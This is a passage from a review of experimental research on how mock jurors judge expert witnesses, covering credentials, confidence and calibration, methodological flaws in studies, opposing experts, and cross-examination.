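This pattern supports the idea that jurors rely more on cues when testimony is difficult, but it also makes relying on this cue seem less foolish. A large fee and a long list of court appearances are reasonable grounds for suspicion, since experts' opinions can drift toward the side that hired them. Jurors who can't follow the argument have more reason to worry about the expert's motives than jurors who can, and they have little else to judge by. None of the three experiments varied whether the testimony was sound, so we don't know whether the suspicious jurors were right or rejected good science because it came from a highly paid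 witness.

### Experience and tested methods

More worryingly, jurors may use credentials even when better information is available. Koehler, Schweitzer and colleagues (2016), in *Science, Technology, or the Expert Witness*, tested this for forensic examiners, who compare a mark from a crime, such as a fingerprint or bite mark, with one from a suspect and judge whether they match. They varied whether anyone had scientifically tested the examiner's method, how much experience the examiner had, and how advanced the technology was.

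In the online part, people read summaries of about 700 words, one about a sexual assault case with bite-mark evidence and the other about an attempted murder case with fingerprint evidence. For the second part, the researchers expanded the fingerprint case into a filmed trial with a script of about 7,500 words. Real jurors and other adults eligible for jury service watched it and then deliberated.

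An experienced examiner made the match seem stronger in both parts, and advanced technology made no difference in either. Scientific testing made the evidence seem stronger to people who read the short summaries but not to those who watched the filmed trial, which is discouraging because the film was more realistic. The difference suggests that people can use information about testing when they read it in a short text, but may overlook it in a longer trial.

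Koehler and his coauthors say, in passages reproduced in Palo Alto University's *Experience Trumps Science in Influencing Jurors*, that the belief in more experienced examiners has "no basis in reality", because research on expertise finds that experience and credentials predict accuracy poorly. They acknowledge that they changed several parts of the examiner's background together, including training, cases worked and court appearances, so their results do not show which of these impressed people or how much of it an examiner would need.

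The same passages suggest a less troubling reason why being told about testing had no apparent effect on jurors. They may already believe that fingerprint comparison works when a competent examiner does it. If so, it would be sensible for them to give the testing little weight and focus on whether this examiner is competent, even though their initial belief is mistaken.

Three related experiments described in *Communicating Forensic Science* (Schweitzer, 2015) give some support to this explanation. The National Institute of Justice, the research agency of the US Justice Department, funded them. The first varied the same three factors as the work with Koehler, so it should not count as separate evidence. The others examined how certain the expert claimed to be, whether there was evidence pointing to innocence, and whether the expert admitted that the method could produce errors.

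Martin and Moore's *Study of Juror Judgments* (2018) reports that admitting possible errors lowered the value of bite-mark evidence but raised the credibility of fingerprint evidence. Schweitzer thought people may have trusted fingerprints more to begin with. People may take an admission of error as honesty if they already trust the method, and as a reason for doubt otherwise.

Across the three experiments, people relied most consistently on the examiner's experience and claimed certainty. Their reliance on certainty fits the confidence heuristic. But these judgments of the evidence often did not carry over into verdicts. Martin and Moore note that experience did not seem to affect whether people voted to convict. In the online experiments with Koehler, experience did influence judgments of guilt, although a majority voted to acquit in every version.

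Deliberation changed some of these results. In Koehler's filmed trial, almost one in five people switched their verdict after deliberating, nearly all from guilty to not guilty, even though their ratings of the evidence hardly changed. In Schweitzer's second experiment, evidence pointing to innocence had little influence at first, but after deliberation it mattered as much as the examiner's experience. Group discussion may therefore lead people to give weight to content they had neglected, though in these experiments it did not make them care whether the method had been tested.

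### Degrees, gender and explanations

Larger recent experiments have separated some of the features that Koehler and his colleagues varied together. Gittings, Giffin and Salerno (2025), in *The Message or the Messenger*, ran three online experiments with 1,853 people in total. All used a murder case in which an expert testified that "touch DNA", the traces left by handling an object, matched the defendant. The expert had either a bachelor's degree or a doctorate in molecular biology. In the first two experiments, the expert was either the technician who had collected and processed the DNA or a supervisor who had only reviewed the report. The last two also varied the expert's gender.

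People rated the expert with a doctorate as more expert in all three experiments, but the degree never had a significant effect on verdicts. A guilty verdict was somewhat more likely when the expert was the technician in the first experiment (p = .04), but this made no difference in the second. In the second experiment, the doctorate raised ratings of general expertise, while handling the evidence raised ratings of expertise about the particular case, a sensible distinction that a single credibility score would miss.

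*The Impact of Expert Witness Knowledge on Perceived Credibility* (Cain and Smith, 2025) used a much wider gap in credentials. The 425 participants read about a man with schizophrenia who was charged with murder and pleaded insanity. A forensic psychologist supported the plea. In one version, the psychologist had a doctorate, board certification and more than 20 years' experience, and had done about 4,000 assessments. In the other, the psychologist had a master's degree and two years' experience, and had done about 100 assessments.

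Total scores on the Witness Credibility Scale were almost the same for the stronger credentials (152.0 out of 200) and the weaker ones (149.4). People were slightly less likely to accept the insanity plea when the better-qualified expert supported it (3.92 compared with 4.28 on a scale from 1 to 7). Cain and Smith count this difference as significant, but their p-value of .031 is from a one-tailed test, which checks for a difference in only one direction. Because they had predicted the opposite result, the two-tailed value of about .06 is fairer, and the reversal may well be due to chance.

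The hired-gun effect could explain this result, if it is real, since 4,000 assessments might suggest a professional witness. The more basic result is that a large difference in credentials hardly mattered. People's existing attitudes to the insanity defense predicted their answers much better than the expert's credentials did. The testimony took only about 45 seconds to read, and many participants did not take in the credentials. Only 35% of those who read about the less qualified expert correctly answered whether the expert was board-certified.

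Gender is a stricter test of whether people judge the expert rather than the testimony, because it has no bearing on whether the testimony is right. The earlier studies that Gittings and her colleagues review had mixed results. Some found that men were more persuasive, particularly on stereotypically male subjects such as cars, while women were more persuasive in cases about child custody or battered women. Others, including *Differences in Expert Witness Knowledge*, found no significant effect.

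Gittings and her colleagues found that the expert's gender had no effect on verdicts. In their second experiment, participants thought women had slightly more expertise about the case, and they found a man's explanation less satisfying if he had only a bachelor's degree. Both results are uncertain because the researchers used one photograph of a man and one of a woman. When they used three of each in the final experiment, the penalty for less educated men did not reappear. Gender may still matter in some kinds of case, but these studies don't suggest that women are at a general disadvantage.

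The best predictor of verdicts was how satisfying people found the expert's explanation. In the first experiment, the testimony supported a guilty verdict, and each extra point on a 7-point satisfaction scale multiplied the odds of that verdict by 1.88. In the later experiments, the figures were 1.53 and 1.44. Gittings and her colleagues advise lawyers to choose experts who explain things well.

These correlations support that advice less strongly than they seem to. The mock jurors rated the explanation after giving their verdicts, so those who had voted guilty had a reason to call it satisfying. To test the direction of cause, the researchers gave half of the participants in the final experiment a muddled version of the testimony with the same facts. This lowered satisfaction only from 6.06 to 5.67 and had no direct effect on verdicts. The researchers did find an indirect path, in which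 the clearer version raised ratings of expertise and higher ratings went with more guilty verdicts, but participants also gave those ratings after their verdicts.

Satisfaction with an explanation also doesn't show that people attended to its content. The muddled expert spoke casually, said "like" a lot and sounded less sure, so the comparison was partly another test of powerless speech. The DNA evidence was identical in every version, so the experiment couldn't show whether a satisfying explanation of bad science would persuade people as easily as one of good science.

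### Jargon and the pull of credentials

This research gives experts little guidance on whether jargon will help or hurt them. In the 1996 PCB trial, technical language seemed to help the eminent expert. *Perceptions of Case Complexity and Pre-Trial Publicity* (Flick and Platania, 2022) found that it hurt. The study's 200 participants read about a driver suing Wal-Mart over a crash with a truck whose brakes the company knew were faulty. An engineer testified for the driver in language that scored either 60.6 or 25.3 on a readability scale from 0 to 100, where higher scores are easier to read. With the harder language, the odds of a verdict for Wal-Mart were 2.66 times as high. Since 88% of all participants found Wal-Mart liable, the researchers suspect that those who didn't had read the evidence less carefully.

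In a 2026 experiment with 142 participants, a prosecution expert gave invalid forensic testimony in either simple or complex terms. The wording did not significantly affect the expert's perceived credibility or participants' confidence that the defendant was guilty, but the simple version increased their confidence in the prosecution's evidence, so plain speech can make bad evidence more convincing. A defense rebuttal lowered all three ratings. Because every participant saw faulty evidence, the experiment can't show whether the rebuttal made people better at telling good evidence from bad or just more skeptical.

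Flick and Platania also tested whether harder language makes people rely on a cue. Before the trial summary, participants read a news story that portrayed Wal-Mart as either good or bad for local communities. Among those who found the company liable, the story affected awards more when the engineer's language was hard. With hard language, awards averaged $2.22 million after the hostile story and $1.71 million after the friendly one. With easier language, they averaged $1.93 million and $2.13 million, respectively.

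The paper treats this as clear support for the theory, but the interaction fell just short of statistical significance (p = .058), as did the effect of the story when the language was hard (p = .064). The hard language may also not have been hard enough to test the theory well. Participants rated the difficulty of the engineer's testimony at only 2.68 on average, on a scale from 1 to 7, and the harder wording raised that rating only when a detailed diagram of the braking system accompanied the testimony.

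Findings on the expert's gender are even less consistent. Flick and Platania describe a 2005 study by Schuller and colleagues in which a male expert was more persuasive than a female one, but only in a highly complex trial. The theory predicts this result if people treat gender as a sign of competence. But Gittings and her colleagues cite a 2012 study by Maeder and colleagues in which women were more influential when the evidence was complex.

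The evidence is therefore mixed on the broad idea that difficulty makes people rely more on cues. The third hired-gun experiment and the 2005 gender study support it, the Wal-Mart study weakly supports it, and the 2012 gender study contradicts it. The narrower claim that difficult testimony makes jurors rely on *credentials* has far less support. Only one of these experiments, from 1996, varied both credentials and difficulty. Its judged probabilities fit the claim, but its verdict results depend on a handful of people.

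The later work on experience and degrees can't fill that gap because it never compared easy testimony with hard testimony. Koehler and his colleagues used a realistic trial and found that experience impressed people more reliably than scientific testing did. But in the recent experiments on education, better credentials raised ratings of an expert's knowledge without winning more verdicts. A convincing test of the 1996 claim would repeat the original four conditions with several times as many people and also vary the quality of the expert's science.

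## Experiments that reveal whether the advisor was right

In the mock trials on demeanor and credentials, such as Cramer and his colleagues' films of a confident psychologist, participants never learned whether the expert was right. In other experiments, participants hear a witness or take an advisor's answer, then learn that the speaker was wrong, and researchers test whether confidence now counts against the speaker. The speakers are mostly eyewitnesses, stock pickers and people guessing weights, so the results apply only indirectly to expert witnesses.

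### Measuring calibration

Suppose two advisors each answer ten questions and get seven right. One says "I'm 95% sure" every time and the other says "70%". The simplest measure of calibration is average confidence minus accuracy, which is 95 − 70 = 25 points for the first advisor and 70 − 70 = 0 for the second.

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, measures the error on each answer separately. A right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and the score is the average squared difference between these values and the stated probabilities. Lower scores are better.

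- 95% advisor: [7 × (1 − 0.95)² + 3 × (0 − 0.95)²] / 10 = (0.0175 + 2.7075) / 10 = 0.2725
- 70% advisor: [7 × (1 − 0.70)² + 3 × (0 − 0.70)²] / 10 = (0.63 + 1.47) / 10 = 0.21

An advisor who always said 50% would score 0.25, so the 95% advisor did worse than someone who admitted to having no idea. Almost all of the penalty comes from the three wrong answers. On each of the seven right ones, the 95% advisor scores better than the 70% advisor (0.0025 compared with 0.09). A listener who judges each answer separately and never adds up the scores will see the overconfident advisor do better most of the time.

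The 70% advisor has a different weakness, since it gives no hint about which three answers to doubt. A third advisor who said 85% before each right answer and 35% before each wrong one would also have a gap of zero, but a Brier score of only 0.0525. When psychologists who study witnesses call someone well calibrated, they usually mean that the person is like this third advisor, confident when right and unsure when wrong.

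### When a confident witness makes a mistake

In the first experiment in Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues' *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007), 48 college students read a transcript about a theft from a room on campus. The key witness was either certain of his testimony or admitted that he wasn't. In half of the transcripts he made an error, saying that the thief left an hour and a half earlier than the victim said. Students found the certain witness more credible than the uncertain one when there was no error, and less credible when there was.

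*Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error* (Jarrett, 2007) reports that the uncertain witness who made the mistake was as likely to produce a guilty verdict as the certain witness who made none. But only about a dozen people read each version, so the experiment could have missed even a fairly large difference in verdicts.

In the second experiment, 103 participants read conflicting testimony from two witnesses to a car accident. One witness was sure of everything. The other was equally sure about the accident and the weather, but less sure about what he had done earlier that day. Participants at first found the confident witness more credible. They then learned that both witnesses were right about the weather and wrong about their earlier activities, and the confident witness lost his lead. Jarrett says the less confident witness overtook him, while Lebensfeld (2022),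 in *Do Evaluators of Eyewitness Evidence Believe Highly Confident Eyewitnesses are Poorly Calibrated*, says the two ended up about equally credible. In both accounts, the confident witness lost more credibility for the same mistake.

Tenney, Spellman and MacCoun (2008) tested whether participants had simply preferred the more modest witness. They added a version in which the less confident witness was wrong about a detail he had been sure of and right about the one he had doubted. They found that credibility depended on whether a witness's confidence matched his accuracy, and that neither confidence nor accuracy alone explained whom participants believed.

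In their other experiment, both witnesses named the wrong person as a passenger in one of the cars. Participants later learned that this person had an identical twin, who was probably the real passenger. The confident witness's credibility fell after the error and recovered once there was an excuse for it.

In *Speaker trustworthiness*, Pozzi and Mazzarella (2023) repeated this experiment online with 108 adults. They also ran a reverse version with 109 others, in which both witnesses named the right passenger but security footage then showed that neither could have seen his face. At each stage, participants rated both witnesses from 1 to 6 and chose which one to believe.

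| What participants knew | Confident witness | Less confident witness | Believed the confident witness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both witnesses wrong** | | | |
| Testimony only | 4.38 | 3.79 | 63% |
| They named the wrong passenger | 2.67 | 4.10 | 22% |
| The passenger had a twin | 4.07 | 3.94 | 63% |
| **Both witnesses right** | | | |
| Testimony only | 4.42 | 4.03 | 65% |
| They named the right passenger | 4.79 | 4.10 | 74% |
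| They could not have seen his face | 3.43 | 3.94 | 49% |

The reverse version is hard to explain if people use confidence only as a shortcut. The confident witness was right, yet he lost his lead when participants learned that he had no basis for being so sure. They seem to have taken his confidence as a sign that he had good evidence, and trusted him less when he turned out not to have it. That is closer to judging content than to following a cue. In the first version, the excuse did not fully restore the witness's rating, which ended slightly but reliably below where it began, whereas the 2008 experiment had found a full recovery.

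These participants had an easy task because they read two witnesses' short statements side by side and the researchers pointed out the error immediately. Lebensfeld's own experiment suggests that people respond less when the information is subtler. Its 752 participants read testimony from a witness to a purse theft, then learned that she had been right about the background details she was sure of and wrong only about the one she had doubted. That should have made her confidence look well founded. Participants rated her confidence from 0 to 10, with 5 meaning appropriately confident. When she had seen the thief clearly and was very sure of her identification, they rated her overconfident both before (6.31) and after (6.19) learning how accurate she had been about the background details. People may notice when a witness is sure and wrong more readily than when she is right to doubt herself.

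Comparing confidence with accuracy also seems to take some mental skill. In *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration*, children aged five and six used a speaker's confidence and accuracy to judge credibility, but only adults judged a speaker less credible when the two didn't match.

### When people have to pay to check

*Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013) tested whether people still penalize false confidence when it takes effort to discover. Participants, mostly students, guessed people's weights from photographs of their heads and shoulders. They then saw an advisor's answer and could revise their own. The researchers invented the advisors but told participants that the advisors had seen full-length pictures. More accurate guesses earned more lottery tickets for a $100 prize.

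Confident advisors said they were 95% sure on average, and unsure advisors said 30%. Half of each group were right about all of the first five photographs, and the other half were wrong about all five. The wrong answers were off by two to four ten-pound bands.

In the first experiment, 184 people saw the true weight after each of those photographs. They found a confident advisor more credible than an unsure one when the advisor had been right (4.00 compared with 3.67), but less credible when the advisor had been wrong (2.23 compared with 2.84).

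People thought less of the advisor who was confidently wrong, but they did not clearly follow that advisor less. The researchers also measured how far people moved their guesses toward the advice, from 0 for no movement to 1 for adopting it completely. People moved further toward accurate advisors (0.84) than inaccurate ones (0.54), but the advisor's confidence made no reliable difference.

The second experiment, with 377 people, varied access to the advisor's record. Some people received free feedback after each of five photographs, some received none, and some could buy it for one lottery ticket per photograph. The table shows how far people moved toward the advice.

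| Feedback | Confident advisor | Unsure advisor | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 | .20 |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 | .003 |
| One ticket per photograph | 0.77 | 0.54 | .011 |

With free feedback, people again gave the confident, inaccurate advisor the lowest credibility rating, 2.39 compared with 2.98 for an advisor who was unsure and inaccurate. When feedback cost a ticket, confidence no longer had a significant effect on credibility ratings, whether the advisor was right or wrong, and people moved further toward confident advisors.

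Only 44% of people in the paying group bought feedback even once. An unsure advisor made them more likely to buy it (53%, compared with 35% for a confident advisor). The advisor's confidence had no effect on people who bought feedback (0.67 for confident advisors and 0.68 for unsure ones), but it had a large effect on those who didn't (0.83 and 0.42). However, people chose whether to buy, so buyers and non-buyers may have differed from the start.

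Some of this behavior is reasonable rather than gullible. One ticket was half the most anyone could win on a photograph, so refusing to pay it may have been sensible. It is also reasonable for people to move further toward an advisor who claims to be 95% sure if they have no reason to doubt the figure. The drop in checking is more troubling, because people follow confident advisors further and so lose more when those advisors are wrong.

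The comparison between free and costly feedback is also uncertain. Sah and colleagues tested each group separately and don't report whether the advantage of confidence was reliably larger when feedback cost a ticket (0.23) than when it was free (0.09).

### When overconfidence is harder to see

The inaccurate advisors in the weight experiments were easy to identify. If an advisor's "95%" were accurate, five misses in a row would happen about once in three million tries. Real overconfidence is usually milder, and Price and Stone (2004) found in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* that people can prefer mildly overconfident advisors even when they see the results.

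In three experiments, college students compared two fictional financial advisors, one fairly well calibrated and one overconfident, who estimated the chance that various stocks would rise. Both made the same call on every stock and were right on 18 of 24, but the overconfident advisor was 15 points more certain, saying 80%, for example, when the other said 65%. Two thirds of the students would rather have hired the overconfident advisor, according to Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001). In the third experiment, the advisors' confidence also affected how many correct calls students thought each had made.

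Price and Stone see this as evidence for the confidence heuristic, but the students may instead have compared the advisors one stock at a time. On the 18 stocks that both advisors called correctly, the overconfident advisor's number was closer to what happened. A student comparing them this way would have seen that advisor do better three times as often as worse. The Brier score avoids this problem because it gives extra weight to large misses. Price and Stone suggest a related explanation, that students found the more extreme forecasts easier to tell apart.

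Sah and colleagues add that Price and Stone's students did not make forecasts of their own and apparently had no money at stake, so they had less reason to follow the advisors' records closely. The 15-point difference may also have been too small for the students to see it as overconfidence.

In Price and Stone's third experiment, students with a higher need for cognition, meaning they enjoy hard thinking more, preferred the overconfident advisor more strongly. This suggests the opposite of what we would expect if confidence works as a peripheral cue, which such students should resist better. A more recent paper, *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, reports that reflective thinkers see moderately confident advisors as more expert than highly confident ones, unless the situation seems to justify certainty. It also finds that advisors can seem more expert by lowering their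 average confidence and varying it more between predictions, as the advisor who switched between 85% and 35% did. Reflective thinking and need for cognition are different traits, so both results could hold, but it is unclear whether careful thinkers are safer from overconfident advice.

More feedback doesn't fully solve the problem. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026) had 89 people judge which way a cloud of dots was moving, with help from seven artificial advisors. Each advisor took part in 54 rounds, and participants saw the correct answer after every round. Some advisors were as accurate as the participant but either more or less confident by 20 points. Participants adapted to the different advisors, which generally improved their answers, but they still missed much of the accuracy they could have gained. They gave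 too much weight to their own judgments and did not consistently apply what they knew about an advisor to individual answers. These errors persisted in a second experiment that described each advisor's characteristics to participants.

### How often jurors see an expert's errors

Confidence counts against an expert only if jurors learn of an error, remember it and blame the expert for it. Each step can fail. The people who declined to buy feedback never saw the errors. Price and Stone's students saw them but still preferred the overconfident advisor, and the accident witness had the twin as an excuse.

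No one seems to have counted how often jurors learn that an expert was wrong. They must rarely learn this about the expert's main opinion, because that opinion usually concerns the question in dispute. If the parties knew for certain whether a chemical had caused a worker's cancer, they would not need experts to argue about it. When the truth comes out, it may be after the verdict. In the eyewitness cases that Wixted and Wells (2017) discuss, juries convicted innocent people whom sincere witnesses had confidently identified, and DNA evidence later revealed the errors.

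An opposing expert doesn't fill this gap. When one toxicologist says another is wrong, jurors only hear a second opinion from someone the other side is paying.

Jurors do sometimes learn of smaller errors. A cross-examining lawyer may show that the expert misread a date, made an arithmetic mistake or said the opposite in an earlier case. These errors resemble the accident witness's mistake about what he had done that day, so a confident expert might lose more credibility over them than a cautious one, though the experiments tested eyewitnesses, not experts. Trials also have an advantage over the weight-guessing task because the opposing lawyer has a strong motive to check the expert's claims, however confident the expert sounds, provided the client can afford the work.

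The security-footage experiment suggests another way to cross-examine an expert. Even without learning that the confident witness was wrong, participants trusted him less because they could see that he had no basis for being sure. Lawyers can often attack the basis of an expert's opinion in the same way, such as by showing that a psychologist interviewed the defendant for only half an hour. But it is harder to tell whether a forensic method can support a confident match than to see that a witness cannot recognize a face he never saw. In Koehler and his colleagues' filmed trial, whether the method had been scientifically tested made no apparent difference.

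## Experiments on telling strong science from weak

Most people can see that a half-hour interview is a weak basis for predicting violence, but flaws in a scientific study are usually harder to spot. To test whether jurors notice them, psychologists run mock trials in which they vary how well the study behind an expert's testimony was designed.

Kovera, McAuliff and Hebert (*Reasoning about scientific evidence*, 1999) used a hostile work environment lawsuit, in which an employee says that harassment has made the workplace abusive. They varied the quality of the expert's experiment, along with cues such as whether other scientists generally accepted the research. The flawed version of the experiment had poor construct validity, meaning it didn't measure what it was supposed to. A study of aggression that recorded only how loudly people talk would have this problem, since loud people aren't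 necessarily aggressive.

The student mock jurors missed the flaw. Whether the research had appeared in a journal affected their ratings of the study and the expert's trustworthiness, but not their verdicts. A later experiment by two of the same researchers did not replicate the publication effect.

### Which flaws mock jurors caught

Later experiments used flaws that a first course in research methods would cover. McAuliff and Duckworth, in *I Spy with My Little Eye*, gave 223 adults in southern California a 16-page summary of a trial in which a man was accused of sexually abusing his 10-year-old stepdaughter. A police officer had interviewed the girl, and a psychologist testified for the defense about a study of how questioning affects children's memories.

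In that study, 200 children had a medical check-up and then answered questions about it. In the sound version, half of the children got neutral questions and half got suggestive ones containing misleading information. The interviewer did not know what the researchers expected to find. Three other versions each had one flaw:

- **Missing control group:** every child got suggestive questions, so nobody could tell whether children would have made just as many mistakes with neutral ones.
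- **Confound:** the neutral questions covered only the main events of the check-up and the suggestive ones covered only minor details, such as the look of the room, so either difference could explain the results.
- **Experimenter bias:** the interviewer knew the predicted results and might have steered the children toward them.

Mock jurors rated the evidence lower than the sound version only when the control group was missing. McAuliff, Kovera and Nunez had found the same thing in 2009 in a harassment case, where the expert's study tested whether sexualized advertisements change how men behave toward women. Mock jurors marked down the study when it had no control group, but not when it had a confound or a biased interviewer.

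When McAuliff and Duckworth asked factual questions about the testimony afterwards, 86% of participants who read the confounded version knew that only the children who got suggestive questions had been asked about minor details. Of those who read the version with the biased interviewer, 90% knew that she had been told the predictions. They remembered these facts but did not treat them as reasons to trust the study less. Control groups are more familiar, and Hans cites a national survey in which 60% of American adults could identify the value of one.

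Mock jurors' ratings of the confounded and biased studies fell between their ratings of the sound version and the version with no control group, and didn't differ reliably from either. The experiment had an 88% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, so it could have missed a smaller one. The results therefore don't show that mock jurors considered the confounded and biased studies sound.

Jurors don't always notice when a study lacks a control group. In a 2008 experiment by McAuliff and Kovera, only people who enjoy hard thinking noticed. Kovera's article for the Association for Psychological Science lists missing control groups among the flaws jurors failed to recognize, a harsher summary than McAuliff and Duckworth give of the same research.

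Noticing the flaw also did little to change verdicts, which didn't vary with the study's quality in either the abuse case or the 2009 harassment case. In the abuse case, the study's quality didn't affect how credible people found the girl either, which McAuliff and Duckworth call reassuring because her testimony never changed. But the expert's study was about whether suggestive questioning distorts what children report, so a juror who distrusted it had less reason to doubt the girl. The unchanged ratings may mean that people saw the flaw but didn't use it when judging her.

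*How methodological cues shape trust in psychological research and legal judgements* also reports that study quality had no effect on judgments of guilt, but warns against reading much into this. Participants read short case summaries with no competing evidence, did not deliberate, and answered a single question about guilt. The research presented to them always pointed toward innocence. Any of these features could have hidden an effect that would appear in a full trial.

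Judges are unlikely to exclude such studies before the jury hears them. Kovera and McAuliff gave judges a version of the harassment case and asked whether they would admit the expert. Of the judges, 17% would do so when the study was sound, 11% when it had no control group, 17% when it had the confound, and 24% when it had the biased interviewer, but these differences were not reliable. If judges miss the flaws, jurors have to rely on the lawyers and the opposing expert to point them out.

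### When another expert disagrees

An opposing expert seems well suited to this job, being able to understand the science and explain the problem directly. Lora Levett and Kovera tested the idea in a 2008 experiment that Hans describes. Community members read about a trial in which the defense expert relied on either a sound or a flawed study. Depending on the version they read, the prosecution called no expert in reply, an expert who criticized the defense expert's methods, or an expert who disputed the testimony without discussing those methods.

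Mock jurors who read testimony from an opposing expert voted guilty more often than those who read none, whether or not that expert discussed the methods of the defense expert's study. The increase was as large when the study was sound as when it was flawed, so the opposing testimony made jurors more skeptical of the defense expert but not more sensitive to the study's quality.

McAuliff and Duckworth found a faint sign of sensitivity in the ratings. Mock jurors rated the sound study above the flawed one only when the opposing expert had addressed the methods, and that difference fell just short of significance. Again, whatever the jurors noticed did not show up in their verdicts.

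Levett and Kovera's later work suggests a reason. Hearing a second expert disagree led mock jurors to question whether scientists generally accepted the research, and they then doubted both experts. Jurors who can't follow the argument have some reason to think a question is unsettled when two specialists contradict each other. But a party can often find an expert to disagree with good science as well as bad, so the disagreement is weak evidence of which kind the jury is hearing.

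Explaining the flaws more clearly may help. In a 2015 experiment by Jones and Kovera, also described in the Association for Psychological Science article, the opposing expert used a visual aid to take mock jurors through the flaws one at a time and show why each undermined the other expert's conclusion. With that aid, the testimony did make jurors more sensitive to the quality of the science. This is a single experiment, but it fits the earlier finding that people can remember the details of a bad study without seeing why they matter.

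### Fingerprints and firearms

Results for forensic evidence are more encouraging, at least for defendants. For *Battling to a draw*, Mitchell and Garrett (2021) ran a mock robbery trial with 1,716 adults eligible for jury service. Some heard no fingerprint evidence. Others heard a prosecution expert link the defendant to a fingerprint, and some of these also heard one of three defense experts. The first explained that comparing fingerprints is subjective and carries a general risk of error. The second had examined the print and found it too poor to support a conclusion. The third had compared it with the defendant's prints and concluded that the defendant could not have left it.

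CSAFE's *Battling to a Draw* (2025), a summary by the forensic statistics center that funded the research, reports the votes. The last column below shows how much each defense expert reduced the 52-point rise caused by the prosecution's expert.

| Fingerprint testimony | Voted to convict | Share of the rise removed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | – |
| Prosecution expert only | 76% | – |
| Defense expert on the method's general risk of error | 58% | 35% |
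| Defense expert who found the print too poor | 38% | 73% |
| Defense expert who excluded the defendant | 32% | 85% |

A defense expert who offered a different conclusion about the print was much more persuasive than one who criticized fingerprinting in general. The general criticism persuaded some people, but it left jurors with only one expert who had compared the prints, and that expert said they matched.

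Participants' values also affected their responses. Before the trial, they said whether they considered it worse to convict an innocent person or acquit a guilty one. After hearing that the print was too poor, those more worried about acquitting the guilty put the likelihood that the defendant had committed the robbery at 69 out of 100, compared with about 55 among the others. The two experts nearly cancelled each other out on this measure when the defense expert excluded the defendant. All groups then averaged between 48 and 53, close to the 47 to 49 given by people who had heard no fingerprint evidence.

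Garrett, Gutierrez and Scurich, in *The Impact of Defense Experts on Juror Perceptions of Firearms Examination Testimony*, ran a similar experiment with testimony from examiners who link fired ammunition to a particular gun. Most participants were willing to convict on the prosecution examiner's testimony if nobody rebutted it. Guilty verdicts fell significantly when the defense called an expert, although the effect varied with the type of testimony. Hans notes that a research scientist who explained the limits of firearms examination weakened the prosecution's case, so a critique of the method can work better than it did with fingerprints. People may have had less faith in firearms examination to begin with, but the two experiments also used different cases and testimony.

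### Why cancelling evidence is not the same as judging it

Levett and Kovera concluded that opposing experts don't work as a safeguard, while Mitchell and Garrett found that opposing experts can neutralize fingerprint evidence. The researchers asked different questions, so their conclusions conflict less than they seem to. Levett and Kovera varied the quality of the first expert's science and tested whether an opposing expert reduced that expert's influence more when the science was bad. Mitchell and Garrett kept the prosecution's testimony the same and measured how much each defense expert reduced its influence. Their experiment therefore can't show whether the same defense testimony would have reduced belief less if the fingerprint comparison had been better.

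Suppose the fingerprint really did belong to the defendant, and the defense found an expert willing to say otherwise. Jurors who heard the same two experts would presumably vote to convict at the same 32%, down from 76%, even though the prosecution's expert was right. A defense expert who cancels out the prosecution's evidence therefore helps guilty defendants facing good comparisons as well as innocent defendants facing bad ones. An experiment with 155 mock jurors has the same limit. A defense expert produced more acquittals after invalid testimony about hair comparison, but everyone in the experiment saw bad evidence, so it couldn't show whether a defense expert would also weaken good evidence.

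The content of the rebuttal matters too. A warning that fingerprint examiners can make mistakes applies to every fingerprint case, so it should lower belief in sharp and smudged prints alike. Testimony that a particular print is too poor to use could help jurors separate strong cases from weak ones, provided defense experts say it mostly when it is true. But jurors would then be relying on the experts to tell the cases apart, and one side chooses and pays those experts.

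General skepticism can still make people more accurate. CSAFE says the public typically believes fingerprint testimony to be infallible, and a little doubt would bring someone who believes that closer to the truth. In the firearms experiment, defense experts lowered belief in the discipline's general reliability as well as in the examination for that case. Whether this made participants more accurate depends on how often firearms examiners make mistakes and how often participants thought they did, and a drop in convictions doesn't measure either.

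Mitchell, quoted by CSAFE, argues that a rebuttal expert can have a more lasting effect on jurors' attitudes than limits on how the prosecution's expert words a conclusion. The reported figures come from judgments of the mock trial, with no later follow-up, so they don't measure how long jurors' doubt lasts.

### Cross-examination aimed at the science

Cross-examination is cheaper than a second expert and happens in far more trials, but it has had mixed results in experiments. Hans notes that it did not make the students in the 1999 harassment experiment more sensitive to the quality of the expert's research. A 2019 experiment by Chorn and Kovera found that it didn't help jurors recognize an unreliable intelligence test, meaning one that gives inconsistent results. But in 2015, Austin and Kovera found that a scientifically informed cross-examination helped people notice a missing control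 group, perhaps because a lawyer can explain a missing comparison in a sentence or two.

*Juror Certainty about Firearm Evidence* (Shooter, Scanlon and Cooper, 2025) found that mock jurors became less certain after a cross-examination that cited criticism of the field of firearms evidence. Further questions from the lawyer who had called the expert did not restore their certainty. That side might therefore struggle to undo even an unfair criticism.

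Salerno and colleagues' PCB trial offers the best evidence that cross-examination can produce sensitivity. All the students heard questions about credentials, pay and past testimony, and half also heard a lawyer expose the flaws in the weaker rat study. The researchers combined each student's verdict and confidence into a score from 1, for complete confidence in the verdict that the weaker study supported, to 22, for complete confidence in the verdict that the stronger study supported.

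In the researchers' statistical model, hearing about the flaws raised accuracy by 4.17 points (p = .002). The simple averages show a much smaller benefit:

| Average accuracy (1–22) | Before deliberation | After deliberation |
|---|---|---|
| Heard about the weak study's flaws | 16.28 | 17.51 |
| Heard only about credentials, pay and past testimony | 15.27 | 16.52 |

The difference is about one point at each stage, on a scale where individual scores varied widely. The model also includes need for cognition and which side had the stronger study, and its figure of 4.17 points may apply only to certain students or to one stage of the experiment. The paper doesn't explain why the two figures differ, so the smaller one is the safer guide to how much an average student benefited.

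Salerno and colleagues also found that discussion made students who had heard about the flaws more accurate, whatever their need for cognition. When the lawyers had talked only about credentials, pay and past testimony, discussion seemed to make students with a low need for cognition less accurate, though this result just missed significance (p = .058). The simple averages again complicate the claim, since they rose by about 1.2 points in both groups.

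The credibility ratings are better evidence that discussion mattered. Even the students who had heard about the flaws rated the two experts almost equally before deliberating, and a clear gap appeared only afterwards. This could explain why some earlier experiments, which had no deliberation, found that cross-examination had no effect. During deliberation, a juror who understands why a control group matters can explain it to the other five.

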